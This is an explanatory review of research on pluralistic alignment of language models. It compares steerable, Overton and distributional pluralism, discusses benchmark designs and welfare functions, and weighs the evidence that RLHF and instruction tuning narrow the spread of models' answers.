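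The obvious use is customization, which is also where the paper comes closest to Althoff's other work. Sorensen and colleagues write that steering a model toward therapeutic values can help in mental health, and they list reframing negative thoughts among the areas where steerable models may be useful. They cite Sharma and colleagues for both points.

Somebody must decide which attributes to allow. Few people would want a model that can write from any hateful perspective on request, but where to draw the line is as open to dispute as the boundary of the Overton window. Broad attributes also encourage stereotypes. A model that answers "as a conservative" or "as a Japanese person" may caricature a varied group.

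Wu and Bodhwani therefore warn against mistaking movement for fidelity. Suppose 60% of older voters support a policy. Without instructions, a model supports it in 50% of its answers; told to answer as an older voter, it supports it in 90%. The model has moved in the right direction but is now 30 percentage points off instead of 10. Their test compares the two gaps:

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_{s=g}, P_H^g)$$

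$P_H^g$ is how people in group $g$ answer, $P_0$ is how the model answers without steering, $P_{s=g}$ is how it answers when steered toward the group, and $D$ measures the difference between two sets of answers. A positive result means steering helped. In the example, the result is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so steering made the model less accurate.

One way to steer is to have a model score possible answers and let a fixed rule choose among them. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) represents the user's wishes as a target between 0 and 1 for each attribute. Given a few worked examples, a language model scores every candidate answer on every attribute, and the system picks the answer closest to the target. Suppose a user wants an answer high on care (1) and low on authority (0). If answer A scores 0.8 on care and 0.6 on authority, its distance from the target is $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.6^2}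 \approx 0.63$. If answer B scores 0.6 and 0.1, its distance is about 0.41, so the system picks B even though A scores higher on care.

Adams and colleagues tested this on moral questions with six attributes and on general requests with five, including helpfulness and verbosity. Choosing at random is right about half the time.

| Model and test | Target described in the prompt | Scoring and distance |
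|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, moral questions | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama 70B, moral questions | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3B, general requests | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama 70B, general requests | 57.2% | 68.4% |

The method beats a plain instruction in every row, but not by much on moral questions, where a far larger model hardly helped. It also only chooses between existing answers, but people can inspect the scores to see why it chose one. Unsteered models leaned toward answers that score high on every attribute, and the distance rule reduced this bias.

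Other researchers steer the model by changing its internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing text. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) treats each value as a direction in this activity. An economist may want an answer about nuclear energy to cover costs and benefits, while an environmental justice advocate may want to know which communities will live near the plants. Pushing a model toward one value can accidentally shift others, so the paper evaluates a method by its effect on the requested values minus this spillover.

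### Distributional pluralism

A model is distributionally pluralistic for a population $G$ if it is as likely to give each response as $G$ is. Researchers can test this by asking the model survey questions and measuring how much its distribution of answers differs from the human one.

A social scientist would want this property in a model used to simulate a population or pilot a survey. It would be strange in a customer service agent, or in a model that a resident asks for advice about car-free streets, since the resident would get one of three positions by chance.

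It also reproduces whatever the population believes, so if most people hold a harmful view, the model will express it most of the time. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers, but this again requires deciding which answers are reasonable. Someone also has to choose the population. This is easy for a simulated US election, but there is no obvious choice for a chatbot with users worldwide.

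Ratto and colleagues add that inequality affects whose opinions appear in the data. They propose weighting views by expertise and fairness as well as by how common they are. This may be right for a model that informs policy, but it changes the goal from describing a population to deciding whose views should count, which doesn't suit a researcher who is simulating a survey and needs to describe the population accurately.

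A model can match a population's overall opinion and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% favor an option and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two percentages still gets the overall figure of 50% right.

Finally, for many open-ended questions, nobody knows how often people would give each answer. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* collects a sample of human responses, estimates the space they occupy, and checks which regions a model's responses miss.

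Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that one model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions, and that Overton pluralism may conflict with distributional pluralism. In the car-free streets example, few residents would explain all three positions, so a model that matches their answers gives only one position at a time and isn't Overton pluralistic. The researchers see each definition as suited to different uses, so a developer has to say which one a product should meet.

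### Three kinds of benchmark

Most benchmarks give a model a single score. Sorensen and colleagues describe three kinds of benchmark that measure multiple objectives separately.

A multi-objective benchmark reports a separate score for each objective. One model is a Pareto improvement on another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose model A scores 8 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness, B scores 7 and 6, and C scores 6 and 9. A is a Pareto improvement on B. Neither A nor C is a Pareto improvement on the other, so both are top models. Anyone who wants a single winner has to state a formula for combining the scores, which others can dispute.

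A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can adapt to different formulas. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a set of trade-off functions, each of which combines the objectives into one number, and let $M_f$ be the model after someone steers it toward the function $f$. The benchmark could reward the model for maximizing

$$\sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} f(M_f)$$

Suppose one function weights helpfulness at 0.9 and harmlessness at 0.1, and another reverses the weights. A fixed model that scores 7 on both objectives gets 7 under each function, for a total of 14. A steerable model that can score 9 on whichever objective has more weight, but only 3 on the other, gets 8.4 under each function, for a total of 16.8.

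A jury-pluralistic benchmark replaces objectives with people. Each juror rates a response, and a welfare function combines the ratings. Sorensen and colleagues give a family of such functions, with a parameter $\alpha$ that sets how much inequality between jurors counts against a response. For two jurors with ratings $r_1$ and $r_2$, the function is

$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{r_1^{1-\alpha} + r_2^{1-\alpha}}{2}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

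At $\alpha = 0$ this is the plain average. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula is undefined and the geometric mean takes its place (here, the square root of the two ratings multiplied together). As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the least satisfied juror matters. Suppose two jurors rate answer A at 9 and 1, and both rate answer B at 4:

| Welfare function | Answer A (9 and 1) | Answer B (4 and 4) | Winner |
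|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average ($\alpha = 0$) | 5 | 4 | A |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Geometric mean ($\alpha = 1$) | 3 | 4 | B |
| Worst-off juror ($\alpha = \infty$) | 1 | 4 | B |

The ratings are the same in every row, so the winner depends on a moral choice about how much one juror's satisfaction can make up for another's disappointment. People who average ratings also make that choice, usually without stating it.

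Jurors may also use the scale differently. Under the plain average, a juror who gives extreme ratings has more influence than one who stays near the middle. The geometric mean partly avoids this problem, because if one juror doubles all their ratings, the scores of A and B rise by the same factor and their ranking doesn't change. Estimating each juror's preferences may take a lot of data, and someone has to choose the jury. Sorensen and colleagues mention that an online community could give more seats to members who face more harassment.

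### Can every value be traded off?

Some philosophers deny that all values fit on one scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) discusses Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinetist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, the same legal career with slightly higher pay would have to be better than the musical one. Many people feel that it would not be, so the two careers don't seem equal either.

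A single score cannot represent values that are neither equal nor ranked, because any two numbers are one or the other. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that trade-off steerable benchmarks, like most of machine learning, are incompatible with the view that values cannot be traded off, and that jury benchmarks also assume a common scale.

Multi-objective benchmarks keep the scores separate, but Wang (2025) shows in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that this only partly avoids the problem. A Pareto comparison keeps two options whenever each is better on some objective, whether the options are equally good overall, they are incommensurable, or one is far better overall but slightly worse in one respect. It therefore can't identify which choices are hard. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that a system that has to act must still pick one option. It can do so by a hidden weighting, by an arbitrary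 rule or by asking a person every time, which is impractical at scale.

The objection depends on a disputed view. Some philosophers think such cases only show that "better" is vague. Ruth Chang argues that the options are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Even if Raz is right, a trade-off function can record what a user asked for without making any claim about the true relative weight of two values. That defense works for steerable benchmarks but less well for juries, where the function settles a conflict between people who may never have agreed to it. Overton pluralism doesn't need relative weights, because the model can describe what each career offers and leave the choice to the user.

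## Does alignment training make models less pluralistic?

In their roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues hypothesize that current alignment techniques can, but do not necessarily, make a language model less distributionally pluralistic, meaning that its distribution of answers matches that of internet users less closely. This hypothesis covers only one of the roadmap's three forms of pluralism. The researchers were less sure about Overton pluralism. RLHF may encourage it if raters like answers that cover several views, but raters also tend to like assertive answers.

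### The theoretical argument

Pretraining uses a penalty called cross-entropy loss, which is larger the less probability a model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose 60% of the people who answer a question online write "yes" and 40% write "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of $q$, its average loss is

$$-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$$

This is lowest at $q = 0.6$, so the model does best by giving each answer as often as people do. The hypothesis concerns internet users because they wrote much of the training text.

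If "yes" earns even a slightly higher reward than "no" in RLHF, a model that only maximizes reward should always answer "yes". *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents this as a theorem about "preference collapse".

Developers usually limit the collapse by penalizing the model for moving away from its pretrained version. But if the penalty is weak, the model can still end up almost always giving the answer that a small majority of raters prefer. Suppose a pretrained model gives answers A and B equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. Under the usual assumptions, training multiplies the model's odds of giving A by $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. At $\beta = 1$ the model gives A 60% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it gives A 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard RLHF can amplify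 majority preferences by several orders of magnitude. The same holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on raters' comparisons without a separate reward model. The size of the effect in real models depends on the settings and the data, so researchers have to measure it.

### How far is a model from the public?

The roadmap measures the gap with Jensen-Shannon distance. If $P$ is how people answer, $Q$ is how the model answers and $M$ is the average of the two, the distance is

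$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the public splits 60/40 on a question, a model that answers 55/45 is about 0.04 away and one that answers 98/2 is about 0.43 away. A model that picks at random is only 0.09 away, so a model can score quite well on a divided question without understanding it.

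Sorensen and colleagues relied partly on two earlier studies. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had been through RLHF, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. On a scale where 1 means a model's answers perfectly match a group's, OpenAI's pretrained davinci model scored 0.77 for both liberals and very conservative people. Text-davinci-003 matched both groups less closely, scoring 0.72 for liberals and 0.66 for very conservative people. AI21's feedback-trained model hardly differed from its pretrained one (0.80 against 0.81 for moderates), which suggests that the loss depends on how a company does the training.

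*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 questions from cross-national surveys. The researchers tested an Anthropic model trained with RLHF and further training on written principles. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy. The model's probability was concentrated on one answer, but the researchers didn't report the same comparison for a pretrained model, so the result doesn't show whether alignment training was the cause.

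They also found a failure of steerable pluralism. By default, the model called sex between unmarried adults "morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, the rate rose to 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russians gave that answer.

### The roadmap's own test

Sorensen and colleagues compared LLaMA, LLaMA 2, Gemma and GPT-3 models before and after alignment training. One test used 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, with the answers of people in Japan, the United States and Germany as targets. The other used a 120-item personality inventory with statements such as "Make friends easily". Pretrained models need examples of the format, so each prompt began with three answered questions. The team chose those answers at random, repeated this five times and averaged the results.

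| Models | Target | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA and Alpaca | Japan | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| LLaMA and Tulu | Japan | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | United States | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 7B | Japan | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 7B | Personality | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | Germany | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3 | Personality | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The distance grew in every comparison except the last. For scale, the American and Japanese publics are 0.26 apart, so the aligned Gemma was about twice as far from Japanese opinion as Americans are. Sorensen and colleagues urged caution about GPT-3 because OpenAI no longer offered the original models. They couldn't confirm how OpenAI had trained the "after" model, or that the "before" model was its base.

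In the appendix, the team shuffled each model's probabilities among the answer options, which keeps the answers equally spread out but removes information about which ones are popular. Shuffling increased Gemma's distance from Japanese opinion to 0.45 for the pretrained model and 0.61 for the aligned one, so both had captured something about that opinion. But the shuffled pretrained model was still closer to the Japanese public than the unshuffled aligned model (0.45 against 0.51). The same was true of LLaMA 2 7B and the United States. Much of the pretrained models' advantage therefore seems to come from spreading their answers out, not from predicting better which answers are popular. Pretrained Gemma spread its answers more evenly than people did.

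This doesn't refute the hypothesis, since a model that almost always gives one answer does misrepresent a divided public. But the test has other limits. The models were small and are now old, and the multiple-choice letter a model picks may not predict what it writes in conversation. The hypothesis is about internet users, while the test used three national publics and a large pool of people who had taken a personality test. Alpaca and Tulu also learned from example answers (instruction tuning) without RLHF, so the result is about alignment training broadly, and the argument about reward can't be the whole explanation.

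### Several views in one answer

A model that gives the same answer every time may still be pluralistic if that answer covers several views. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tested this in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* by comparing Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones. On the contested questions, the pretrained model mostly answered either "yes" or "no", while the chat version presented both sides much more often. The chat version's answers to the same question were also more alike than the pretrained model's (0.36 against 0.17 on a measure of shared words) and about eleven times as long.

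Lake and colleagues then looked for useful information that the chat version had dropped. Pretrained answers that contained something the chat answer lacked were usually unhelpful. They concluded that alignment had reduced distributional pluralism but increased Overton pluralism.

That is a good reason not to treat every loss of variety as a loss of viewpoints. But presenting both sides of a yes-or-no question is relatively easy, and the newer aligned models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested covered only 39% of people's viewpoints on average. Lake and colleagues used the pretrained model's own answers as their reference, rather than the human-supported views that Wu and Bodhwani call for. A view that the model never expressed therefore could not count as missing. GPT-4 judged both helpfulness and coverage, and it may overlook what is missing from a view it rarely encounters. A stronger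 test would have people rate the same model's answers before and after alignment.

### Tests on newer models

The loss of distributional pluralism also appears in newer models. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on seven datasets, including opinion surveys and film reviews. The tuned version matched the target distribution less closely than the pretrained version in 20 of 21 comparisons.

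Steerable pluralism also declined. The researchers showed models several examples, such as one person's survey answers, and asked them to predict the next one. Tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. The team tried three prompt formats for each tuned model and reported the best score, so an unfamiliar format probably doesn't explain the decline. On tests of general ability, where each question has a right answer, tuning helped more often than it hurt.

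Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tracked the loss across training stages. They asked models to give answers in stated proportions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and measured what share of the answers would have to change to match. For OLMo 2, this error was 0.24 after pretraining, 0.32 after instruction tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in a Mistral model that had no RLHF stage. More pretraining on ordinary text and code did not make a Qwen model worse at the task, so the kind of training seems to be the cause, not the amount.

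The problem may be growing. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predict the choices of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Instruction tuning made predictions worse, and in the Qwen family the effect grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The effect is still small, and many of the experiments concern language or reasoning, not values. Overconfidence can't fully explain the worse predictions, because the tuned models were also less accurate at picking people's actual choices.

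*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) also followed OLMo 2 through its training stages. The model's match with human opinion fell on two datasets but rose on the World Values Survey, perhaps because the later training data suited a global population better. Whether alignment training reduces distributional pluralism can therefore depend on which population researchers compare the model with.

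Aligned models can also describe distributions they fail to reproduce. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick A 70% of the time, it picked A every time, but it described the same distribution correctly in a single answer. On 100 Pew questions, its error was 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people and 0.22 when they asked it once for the percentages.

In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) likewise asked tuned models for percentages but read the pretrained models' probabilities directly. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming every answer is equally common, the tuned Qwen2.5 72B scored 27.6 and the pretrained version 13.3. Across models, tuning helped on questions where most people agree but hurt on questions that divide them, which matter most for pluralism. Stating percentages is closer to Overton than to distributional pluralism, because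 the model reports several views at once. Those percentages may be all a researcher needs to pilot a survey.

Evidence from open-ended writing is harder to interpret. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat themselves and resemble one another, and *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that 23 models' answers were more alike than people's in all 13 languages tested. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that the first paper judged how similar answers to one prompt were by using answers to unrelated prompts as the baseline. Any two answers on the same topic would look similar by that standard. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but prompting alone made the answers more varied.

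Comparing aligned models with people doesn't show that alignment caused the similarity. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) instead compared the pretrained and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, each of which answered 200 questions ten times. The pretrained version gave an average of 9.3 distinct kinds of answer per question, and the tuned version gave 3.6. But the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, where less variety can be an improvement. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that after alignment, Llama 3 8B was about a third as diverse but scored almost six times as high for quality. Neither result is a direct measure of pluralism, because varied answers can all express the same view.

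### Can different training prevent the loss?

The roadmap suggested training models on survey data but left open whether this would carry over to new questions. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tried it on a small, already aligned Llama model. Average error was 0.22 before this training and 0.13 on unseen Pew questions after it. But a second version, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, became worse at creative tasks.

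Sorensen and colleagues designed Spectrum Tuning to work more generally. It trains a pretrained model on more than 90 tasks from over 40 datasets. Each training example contains a description of a task, such as predicting one person's opinions, followed by several answers from the same source in random order. The model learns to predict only the answers. It has to predict the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by giving each plausible answer a probability that matches how often that answer occurs. After that, it can use the earlier answers to adjust to the particular person. The method thus trains distributional and steerable pluralism together, using the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining.

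The team tested it on datasets that it had kept out of training. These are averages over the three model families:

| Measure | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with the target distribution (lower is better) | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Distinct valid outputs in 100 tries, given a description | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| The same, given a description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

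The mismatch here is the square of Jensen-Shannon distance, so the figures look smaller than the roadmap's. Pretrained models are not a practical answer by themselves because most of what they produce without examples is invalid, as the second row shows.

Spectrum Tuning matched distributions better than pretraining in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and did worse in one. It mostly tied with pretraining on steerability. On general tests, the resulting models are about as capable as pretrained ones but worse than standard instruction-tuned models. They often miss specific requests, such as to answer in five words. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that good chat performance and these forms of pluralism may conflict so much that developers will need separate models for each, or a way to combine the models when generating answers.
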